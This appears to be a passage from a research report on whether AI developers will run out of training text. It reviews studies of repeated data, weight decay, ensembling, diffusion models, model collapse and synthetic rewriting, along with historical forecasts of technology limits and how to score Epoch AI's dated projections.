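The experiments behind Epoch AI's repetition factor date from 2023, and Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) later published them in a journal. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. For a given amount of compute, up to four passes over a dataset gave almost the same loss as new text would have. Each further pass added less. The team described this with the formula

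D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes over them after the first. D′ is the amount of new text that would have been as useful as all the passes combined. R* determines how quickly repeats lose their value. However long training continues, D′ cannot exceed U × (1 + R*).

Muennighoff's team put R* at about 15. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted the same formula to newer runs on up to 2.6 billion distinct tokens and got 4.4. On Epoch AI's central estimates, about 100 trillion distinct tokens of web text are worth using. After four passes R is 3, so with the lower R* that text is equivalent to 100 + 100 × 4.4 × (1 − e^(−3/4.4)), or 317 trillion new tokens.

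| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in new tokens if R* = 15 (trillions) | Worth in new tokens if R* = 4.4 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 | 317 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 | 525 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 | 540 |
| Unlimited | | 1,600 | 540 |

The two fits give nearly the same result for four passes, but their results for forty differ almost threefold. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about a factor of three but should be much less confident about a factor of ten.

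Even the lower column may be too generous for many passes, because the formula assumes that repetition never does harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. They counted every repeated token as new in the Chinchilla formula and then added a penalty, which in its simplest form is

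P × R × N/U

P is a constant and N is the number of parameters. The penalty grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the dataset grows. A fuller version of the formula implies that beyond a certain compute budget, a developer should train a larger model for fewer passes. To test this, the team trained one model according to each formula, both with 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

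Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text without relying on a fitted formula. They trained models of the same size on new and on repeated text, then found how much new text gave the same loss. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as new text. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after four or five passes in models that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models that processed 300. At that average, ten passes are worth 5.5 times the original dataset (1 + 9 × 0.5).

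Their results for four passes roughly match the worked example. Four passes over 1 billion tokens trained a model with 59 million parameters about as well as 3.4 billion new tokens would have, and a model with 1 billion parameters about as well as 2.8 billion would have.

The best number of passes through a dataset depends on how much distinct text there is per parameter. With the dataset fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. That would be bad news for the biggest developers if it meant that larger models tolerate less repetition whatever the size of the dataset. But when Chai and Xiong enlarged the dataset in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed near four, from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion.

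The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text and the order of training. After 16 passes over code, a small model was clearly worse than at its best, while 16 passes over books did no such harm. Repeating each portion of text many times in a row did far more damage than repeatedly going through the whole dataset.

### Getting more out of a fixed dataset

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with scarce text and unlimited computing power, starting with 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, adding passes over the text or parameters eventually made the models worse. Much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step and so makes memorising harder, fixed this. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Lovelace and colleagues later found that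 weight decay at ten times the usual setting cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

With this change, loss kept falling as Kim and colleagues enlarged the model to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the Chinchilla size for that amount of text. They then trained several such models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. The standard method would have needed 2.1 times as much text to match the loss of the best single model, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five. The paper's headline data efficiency gain of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. These gains are in addition to the gain from repeating text, because the standard method already used the best number of passes.

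The team repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their fitted curves, which they describe as noisy, suggest that the gains would stay about the same with more text.

These gains take an enormous amount of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the team's rule of thumb for ensembles implies, the ensemble took 140 × 16 × 5, or about 11,000, times as much compute as a single compute-optimal pass over the same text. For 100 trillion tokens, a compute-optimal pass takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so such an ensemble would take over 3 × 10³¹. That is nearly 70,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, and if training compute grows fivefold a year, no developer would reach it before 2032. Smaller gains take less compute. Kim and colleagues also transferred 83 per cent of an ensemble's advantage to a single small model by training it on the ensemble's output,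 but this saves compute only when people use the model, because a developer still has to train the ensemble first.

Researchers continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. However, about half of the improvement over the default run on 4 billion tokens came from training a single model with smaller batches and repeated passes over the data. The 73-billion-token run used the default settings, so the comparison partly reflects better tuning.

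Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that extra compute can make a model worse if developers keep their settings fixed. On 100 million tokens, the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and loss rose with more compute. When Baron's team adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to the size of each run and added ensembles, loss fell to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and to just under 3.20 at ten times that budget. None of their models had more than 398 million parameters.

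### Do diffusion models solve the problem?

Some researchers have proposed using diffusion language models when text is scarce. These models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens rather than predict the next token, so they have different gaps to fill on each pass over a text. A team at Carnegie Mellon University reported in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) that diffusion models outperform next-token models when data is scarce and compute is abundant.

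Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that diffusion models need two to five times as much data as ordinary models when trained on each text only once, but tolerate far more repetition. Their fitted law implies that a model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over 1 trillion tokens before its loss began to rise. That figure is extrapolated well beyond the team's experiments, and it estimates when repetition starts to do harm, not how much the thousandth pass adds.

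In later comparisons, diffusion models lost most of their advantage. Xu and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million tokens. With the usual weak weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two models were about equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes the benefit mainly to randomly hiding tokens and finds that ordinary models can match it with suitable settings.

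Masking seems to be the useful part of the idea, and developers can add it to ordinary training. When Xu and colleagues added it to training with strong weight decay, models improved about as much as they would have with 1.3 times as much distinct text. They tested models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and estimated the gain for datasets of 200 million to 400 million tokens.

Another small gain comes from sparse training, in which many of a model's connections are switched off at any moment and the active set changes during training. Wu and colleagues found that switching off half the connections raised R* from 4.4 to 6.9, so the most a dataset can be worth rises from 5.4 to 7.9 times its size. They fitted their law to 500 runs and checked it on models equivalent to ordinary ones with up to 7.7 billion parameters.

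### Model collapse and the reply

Synthetic text could in principle remove the shortage, since a model can generate as much as its owner will pay for. The best-known objection is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. In the simplest case, which *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) calls fully synthetic, each model trains only on the previous model's output.

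Suppose one human document in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and the first model reproduces this frequency perfectly. Its developer generates 10,000 documents to train a second model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. Then the second model never learns about the disease and cannot pass it on. Each generation loses more of the rare material, and common material takes its place. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors learn as if they were facts. After enough generations, the output is narrow and no longer resembles human writing.

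Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this happens because each generation throws away the earlier data. If developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it, they can avoid collapse. A simple calculation shows why. Let each "model" be an estimate of an average, and let one batch of data give an error variance of v. If every generation uses only the last one's output, each adds a new error of the same size, so the variance after k generations is k × v and grows without limit. If instead every generation keeps all earlier batches, the newest batch is only one kth of the data. It adds v/k², and the total is

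v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), named after this limit, also finds that keeping all the data prevents the runaway decline. This holds even if the human share of the data shrinks towards zero as synthetic text accumulates. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) therefore argues that a lasting minimum share of human text is enough to prevent collapse but not necessary.

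*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disputes the reply. It argues that mixing synthetic with real data generally fails to prevent degradation unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small, and that larger models usually degrade more when the synthetic data differ much from real data. The mathematics may be right, but one of the comparisons behind it holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example displaces a real one. A developer who has run out of human text chooses instead between adding synthetic text and adding nothing. The theoretical guarantee for accumulating data also has exceptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that it holds for sufficiently well-behaved models but constructs others that collapse even when data accumulate.

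For forecasts about the next few years, the fully synthetic case matters little, because developers have archives of human text and no reason to delete them. Kim and colleagues tested a more realistic case by training a 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus the output of another model of the same size. Its loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone.

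### Rewriting web text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the most informative controlled study of synthetic text in pretraining, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages, either in clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters from a few keywords.

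The best mixture was about 30 per cent rewritten text and 70 per cent original web text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone five to ten times faster. Rewritten text by itself was no better than web text, and textbooks by themselves were clearly worse. Using a generator with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably help. In the single round of generation the study covers, rewritten text caused no degradation, but the mixtures with textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

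The five- to tenfold speed-up probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so part of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad pages, which developers already do by filtering. The best mixture, one part rewritten text to two parts original, also limits how far synthetic text can stretch the supply, because 100 trillion human tokens would support a dataset of only 150 trillion. If a rewritten token is worth the same as a human one, the extra 50 trillion would cover less than six months of growth at 2.4-fold a year. A high synthetic share also worked less well for larger models than for smaller ones.

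Synthetic text is most likely to fall short on broad factual knowledge. A textbook written from keywords takes its facts from the model, whereas a rewritten page takes them from a person. In mathematics and programming, developers can use software to filter out the model's errors, but nobody has a comparable check for history, medical advice or literary judgement. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained heavily on textbook-style data, reported better reasoning but conceded weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

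### How far the results carry

Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 6,000 times the largest dataset that Lovelace and colleagues used and over 20,000 times the largest in Kim's experiments. The best reason to extrapolate from these experiments to the largest models is Chai and Xiong's finding that the ratio of text to parameters determines how much is lost by repeating text. If that holds, the largest models should gain about as much from four passes as small ones do. Overtrained models may gain more. At 200 tokens per parameter, the ratio of Llama 3-70B, Chai and Xiong's formula puts the half-value point at nearly ten passes. This would offset part of the extra demand for text that overtraining creates.

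The larger factors are less certain. Most of the experiments measured loss on unseen text and included few or no tests of what the models could do. The constants also change with the training method, as the two values of R* show, and Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. A factor of about three from repetition seems likely to hold for the largest models, and a further factor of two from better settings is plausible. Any larger factor is speculative until a large developer publishes a test.

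The simplest way to use these results in a forecast is to convert each gain into a delay. If a method makes text g times as useful and demand for text grows by a factor of r each year, the method postpones a data bottleneck by ln g / ln r years. The table gives this delay for Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year and for the largest disclosed dataset's growth rate of 1.42-fold a year.

| Method | Largest model tested (parameters) | Distinct tokens | Gain | Delay at 2.4-fold growth (years) | Delay at 1.42-fold growth (years) |
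|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Weight decay and five-model ensemble (Kim and colleagues) | 5 × 1.4 billion | 200 million | 3.75 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| The same, extrapolated to infinite compute | None | 200 million | 5.2 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Masking, on top of strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | 200–400 million | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
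| Sparse training, highest possible value of repeats (Wu and colleagues) | 7.7 billion | 0.5–2.6 billion | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Some of these gains overlap, so adding the delays together would overstate the total. The table leaves out repetition because Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for it. If the largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4-fold a year and reached that stock in early 2029, strong weight decay would postpone a bottleneck to about the start of 2030. The full extrapolated gain would postpone it by roughly another year.

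Kim's experiments suggest that a shortage of text can still limit progress. On 200 million tokens, the standard method reached a loss of 3.75 at best, and infinite compute would lower that to an estimated 3.17. With unlimited text, the fitted curves fall to about 1.9. Unlimited compute would therefore make up for a little under a third of the improvement that unlimited text would bring. To put off a bottleneck indefinitely while demand grew 2.4-fold a year, researchers would have to double data efficiency every nine or ten months, and no experiment so far has shown a series of gains like that.

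## How earlier predictions of technology limits fared

Engineers, geologists and economists have often predicted that a limit would soon stop the growth of a technology or industry. The share of these predictions that came true is a base rate, which gives a starting point for judging forecasts about data. Of six well-known predicted limits, three arrived near the forecast date, two did not arrive, and one is still disputed. In all six cases, the technology or industry as a whole kept growing past the forecast date, although improvement in the speed of single processors slowed sharply.

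### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned template onto a silicon wafer. From 1977 experts predicted that this method, optical lithography, could not print features smaller than about 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it before the end of the 1980s. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced how they had reached that figure, drawing on interviews with over a hundred people in the industry. The starting point was a standard formula in optics:

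R = k × λ / A

R is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, A is the numerical aperture (a measure of lens size) and k depends on the rest of the process. The experts took 240 nanometres as the shortest practical wavelength, 0.167 as the largest aperture and 1 for k. These values give an R of 240 / 0.167, or about 1,440 nanometres.

Chipmakers' own requirements limited the aperture. A larger lens prints finer lines but keeps them in focus over a smaller depth, 0.5 × λ / A². Chipmakers wanted that depth to be three times the feature size, which requires A to be at most 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. During the 1980s they learned to work with a depth equal to the feature size, which allows an aperture of 0.5, and Nikon and Canon learned to make much larger lenses. These changes lowered the limit on feature size to 480 nanometres. Better light-sensitive coatings and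 tighter process control then reduced k to 0.5 in the laboratory, which lowered the limit to 240 nanometres.

The formula was correct, but the experts assumed its inputs would keep their current values. Epoch AI made a similar mistake in 2022 when it based its estimate of the stock of good text on the mix of sources that developers used at the time.

By 1994, according to Henderson, experts put the limit of optical lithography at 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three to four years, but they were wrong again. Resor, in a trade magazine, describes a later industry plan under which optical lithography would last six more years, and says the plan "didn't last long". The industry blog SemiWiki reports that optical methods eventually reached the 14-nanometre generation of chips. Fourteen nanometres is only the generation's name. The closest repeated features on such chips were about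 40 nanometres apart, still far below any limit that experts had named. Chipmakers did not begin mass production with a successor, extreme ultraviolet light, until around 2019.

Henderson warns that a forecast of this kind can be self-fulfilling, because companies stop investing in a technology they believe is finished. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, but Pease recalls that the X-ray and electron-beam programmes of the 1970s and 1980s failed to displace the optical method. Henderson points out that if one of them had succeeded on schedule, people would have concluded that the formula had predicted it.

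### Three limits that arrived

IPv4, the internet's original numbering scheme, has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. A central body called IANA gave them out to five regional registries in blocks of 16.8 million. Forecasters therefore knew the exact size of the stock and could track its use, which nobody can do for text. Even so, their estimates of when the addresses would run out ranged from 2008 to 2020 over a decade of debate, mainly between Tony Hain and Geoff Huston (CircleID, 2010).

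Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific registry APNIC, published forecast dates that anyone can compare with the outcome. IANA handed out its last IPv4 blocks on 3 February 2011, according to ARIN's *The IANA IPv4 Free Pool has Depleted* (2011). The 2007 forecast in the table comes from a mailing-list exchange in Chirgwin's *IPv4 Exhaustion* (2011), the next from APNIC (2010), and the last from CircleID.

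| Huston's forecast | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 22 May 2010 | 8 months too early |
| October 2010 | 10 June 2011 | 4 months too late |
| December 2010 | 23 February 2011 | 20 days too late |

In October 2010 Huston called his forecast "pretty unreliable" and said it became less reliable as exhaustion approached, probably because a few large requests could by then decide the date. For example, when IANA gave two blocks to APNIC, it triggered a rule that gave each registry one of the last five. The largest text datasets also depend on decisions at a few companies, so a forecast of their size could go wrong in the same way.

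Networks could still get addresses after the central pool ran out. From April 2011 APNIC limited each account holder to 1,024 addresses from its last block, and APNIC (2015) still listed 11 million as available more than four years later. Huston (2005), in *Numerology*, had already asked whether people wanted a date for the exhaustion of addresses or for the end of IPv4 itself. Neither meant an end to the internet's growth. The number of people online rose from about 2 billion in 2010 to about 6 billion in 2025, as network operators let many devices share one address, bought unused addresses from each other, and gradually adopted IPv6, a newer scheme with vastly more addresses.

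Oil in the United States followed a similar course at first. In 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast that the country's output would peak in about 1965 if it had 150 billion barrels of recoverable oil, or about 1970 if it had 200 billion. Output peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day. Imports filled the gap, so Americans kept using more oil until the late 1970s, though the country became more exposed to that decade's price shocks. Companies later learned to extract oil from shale, and output passed its 1970 level in 2018.

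The third limit ended the rise in processor clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. The power a chip uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance it has to charge, V the voltage and f the clock speed. For decades each generation of smaller transistors ran at a lower voltage, so designers could raise the speed without overheating the chip. In the early 2000s the voltage stopped falling in step, because very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor if designs continued on the same path. Intel had hoped to take its Pentium 4 design to 10 gigahertz, but it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version in 2004. Clock speeds had risen more than thirtyfold in the previous ten years, and they have not even doubled in the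 two decades since.

This limit did slow something that users cared about. In their standard textbook on computer design, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that single-processor performance grew about 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003 and 23 per cent a year from 2003 to 2011. Programs that could not divide their work among several processors gained speed much more slowly. Total computing power kept growing fast because designers put more processors on each chip, and the graphics chips that developers use to train AI models have thousands of small ones.

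### One failed forecast and one disputed one

In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) would become scarcer by 1990, as measured by their inflation-adjusted prices. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Manufacturers had found substitutes for some of the metals, and a cartel that had held up the price of tin collapsed in 1985.

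The bet had clear terms, but it covered only one decade, which started when prices were high. Katherine Kiel and colleagues reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The result is therefore good evidence that the forecast for the 1980s was wrong, but only weak evidence that metals never become scarcer.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2013 Robert Colwell, who had led the design of several Intel processors, said that 2020 was the earliest date at which one could call it dead, and that he might accept 2022. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and its B200, announced two years later, has 208 billion. That is 2.6 times as many, so his forecast was wrong about the product that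 customers buy. But the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, and each has only 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100, which fits his forecast if a chip means a single piece of silicon.

The table sorts the six cases by the three claims people make about data. For lithography, clock speeds and Moore's law, "exhaustion" means engineers reached the predicted physical limit.

| Case | Forecast | Exhaustion near the date? | Bottleneck? | Plateau in the wider activity? |
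|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical lithography | 1977, for the 1980s | No | No | No |
| US oil output | 1956, for 1965–1970 | Yes | Partly, relieved by imports | No |
| Metals | 1980, for 1990 | No | No | No |
| Clock speeds | 2001, for the following years | Yes | Yes | Only in single-processor speed |
| IPv4 addresses | 2007, for 2010 | Yes | Partly, relieved by sharing and resale | No |
| Moore's law | 2013, for 2020–2022 | Disputed | Partly | No |

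### What larger studies found

Six cases are very few, but several research teams have graded hundreds of forecasts at a time. Of these studies, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, has the most detailed published method. Mullins's team took 761 gradable forecasts, all for at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and established the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event occurred between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts, or 35 per cent, succeeded.

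| Method | Forecasts graded | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating trends in data | 80 | 48% |
| Extrapolating trends by judgement | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

A forecast's time span made no clear difference to its chance of success. The success rate was 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts, 33 per cent for those of 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent for longer ones. Forecasts about technology succeeded 37 per cent of the time, and those about the economy less than 20 per cent.

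The differences between methods may be a weak basis for judging Epoch AI's projections, which extrapolate trends in data. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so their low score may reflect that report more than expert judgement in general. Results also varied widely within a method. Among the documents that extrapolated data, NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right 68 per cent of the time and a United Nations report on agriculture 20 per cent.

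Mullins compared these rates with the 21 per cent that a random guess would achieve and concluded that every method did better, but expert forecasts scored below 21 per cent. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, so its failure to show that isn't evidence that the method was better. The 21 per cent figure is also fairly arbitrary, because it assumes that events fall at random within a 59-year period, a length set by the longest forecast and the largest error in the sample.

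The 30 per cent rule can also pass one forecast and fail another that missed by fewer days. Huston's 2007 forecast for IPv4 looked 2.7 years ahead and missed by 26 per cent of that span, so it would pass. His October 2010 forecast missed by only half as many days, but that was more than 50 per cent of its much shorter span, so it would fail. The rule needs a minimum margin, such as six months, for forecasts about the next year or two.

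An earlier study from the same group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), covered about 300 forecasts and found that longer-range ones did worse. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the 2013 study's success rates as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones. The 14 per cent figure conflicts with the 35 per cent that Mullins's later study found for long-range forecasts. The wider range of subjects in Mullins's study cannot explain the gap, because its technology forecasts did slightly better than the rest. The gap more likely comes from the choice of documents, which the funder of Mullins's study selected partly for their analytical rigour.

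Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In both studies, events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later. But researchers can calculate a timing error only for an event that has happened, so a forecast of a shortage that never came would not count as late. In Mullins's main analysis, 187 of the 423 forecasts (44 per cent) had no date on which the event happened.

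Kott and Perconti report much better results. They collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020, including some from a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76 in the published version of their paper. But the grading was generous. A technology counted if any country had a tested prototype by 2020, no matter how early it appeared, and the experts could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats. The 0.76 average therefore cannot be compared with Mullins's 35 per cent.

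Forecasts about computing have repeatedly proved more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technology were much more accurate than those about weapons and vehicles, and Fye's team found that forecasts about computing and robotics did better than those in other fields. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviewed 100 forecasts from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 80 per cent of those about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. Most of these forecasts were of new capabilities, though, so their accuracy supports predictions that computing will keep advancing more than predictions that it will stop.

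Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that anyone can learn much from such studies, including Mullins's, which he had commissioned for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. The 1964 RAND report predicted a central data store with "wide access", which could mean thousands of users or billions. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so a success rate of 50 per cent doesn't show whether they were overconfident. He also found few comparisons with a simple forecasting method, so nobody knows how hard the questions were. Mullins compared the forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by that comparison.

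*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) offers a better method where yearly data exist. In its simplest model, next year's change equals the average past change plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so the error bars widen as the forecast extends further ahead. For text, a scorer could apply the model to the size of the largest training dataset, get a range of dates when it would reach the stock of available text, and compare that range with Epoch AI's.

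### Turning the tally into a prior

A prior is the probability a scorer starts from before looking at the evidence about a particular forecast. The raw share of past successes is a poor choice when there are only six cases, because zero successes would imply that success is impossible. A common correction, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

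p = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here s is the number of successes and n the number of cases. The same assumptions give a 90 per cent interval for the underlying rate. The table shows the results for the six cases, with alternative counts for the two doubtful entries.

| Question | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limit arrive near the date? | 3 of 6 | 50% | 23–77% |
| The same, counting Moore's law as a success | 4 of 6 | 63% | 34–87% |
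| Does the activity level off? | 0 of 6 | 13% | 1–35% |
| The same, counting single-processor speed | 1 of 6 | 25% | 5–52% |

These intervals are wide but still too narrow, because they are calculated as if the six cases were independent and typical. Three come from the chip industry, and better lithography is one of the main reasons Moore's law lasted so long. The cases are also famous, and people remember forecasts that failed badly or succeeded surprisingly well. Henderson studied lithography because it had outlived so many predictions, and Huston's forecast was one of many about IPv4. Hubbert is famous for forecasting the American peak, but in the same 1956 paper he forecast that world output would peak in about 2000, at roughly 34 million barrels a day. Actual output that year was more than twice as high and still rising. Adding this forecast would lower the first estimate from 50 to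 44 per cent.

Mullins's larger sample can stabilise the estimate for dates. If a scorer gives its 35 per cent success rate the weight of six more cases, the combined estimate is (3 + 0.35 × 6) / 12, or about 43 per cent, with an interval of roughly 20 to 65 per cent. The weight of six is a judgement. It is far below the sample's full 435 forecasts because few of them predict that a limit will bind. Only three, for example, come from *The Limits to Growth*, the best-known book of such predictions.

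The scorer should then adjust for how text differs from these cases. An uncertain stock makes the date harder to predict. Huston knew how many addresses remained and was still months out, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of the text stock spans a factor of ten. This is a reason to go below 43 per cent for a forecast that names a narrow range of years. A plateau also seems less likely than for a resource that is used up, because developers can train on the same text again and generate more. But nothing could completely replace a faster clock, and some uses of text might likewise have no good substitute.

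A reasonable prior is therefore about a 35 to 40 per cent chance that text of a stated kind runs out near the forecast date, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI capabilities level off by then. A forecaster who put the chance of levelling off at 90 per cent would need strong evidence specific to AI. Scorers can use the prior as the baseline that a forecaster has to beat.

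## How to score a dated forecast, worked on Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI attached probabilities to its dates, so anyone can score its projections with a formula. The score depends heavily on what counts as running out of text. The 2022 forecast scores very well if running out means that a dataset is larger than the stock Epoch AI estimated that year, but badly if it means that developers have used all the text worth using. The 2024 forecast is doing well so far, but the event it predicts isn't due yet. All scores below are as of 1 December 2026, or 2026.92 in decimal years.

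### Scores for yes-or-no questions

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The formulas here are penalties, so lower scores are better. The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007), writes them as rewards, with the opposite sign.

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the Brier score is

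(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be Yes and 0 if it is No. Some authors add the same term for the probability of No, which doubles every score, so a reader should check which version a published figure uses.

The logarithmic score is

−ln(probability given to the outcome that occurred)

The table scores Epoch AI's estimate of a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

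| Outcome by 2040 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| No such slowdown | 0.2² = 0.04 | −ln 0.8 = 0.22 |
| Slowdown | 0.8² = 0.64 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |

The estimate isn't due yet. Only a slowdown could settle it before 2040.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 20 per cent but considers quoting some other probability p. The expected Brier score is

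0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p² = (p − 0.2)² + 0.16

which is lowest when p is 0.2. A simpler penalty, the plain difference between p and o, lacks this property. Its expected value is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is lowest when p is 0, so the forecaster would do best to claim certainty.

Gneiting and Raftery compared scoring rules on about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts were overconfident, and under four proper scores they did best when their spread was made 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide. Under an improper score, which rewarded only the probability density at the observed value, they did best when their spread was cut to a twentieth of its original width.

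The Brier score suits rough probabilities such as Epoch AI's 20 per cent because the penalty for a single forecast cannot exceed 1. The logarithmic score has no upper limit. If an event happens that one forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance and another 0.01 per cent, their Brier scores are nearly equal (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score is therefore better when it matters how small a probability was. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, and that ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecaster over the other.

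### Scores for dates

Epoch AI's main projections are dates with intervals. The interval score charges a forecaster for the width of the interval and adds a penalty if the event falls outside it. If the interval runs from l to u and the event happens at x, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x misses the interval)

Here α is the probability the forecaster assigned to outcomes outside the interval. For a 90 per cent interval, α is 0.1, so each year by which the outcome misses the interval adds a penalty of 20 points. For an 80 per cent interval, the penalty is 10 points a year.

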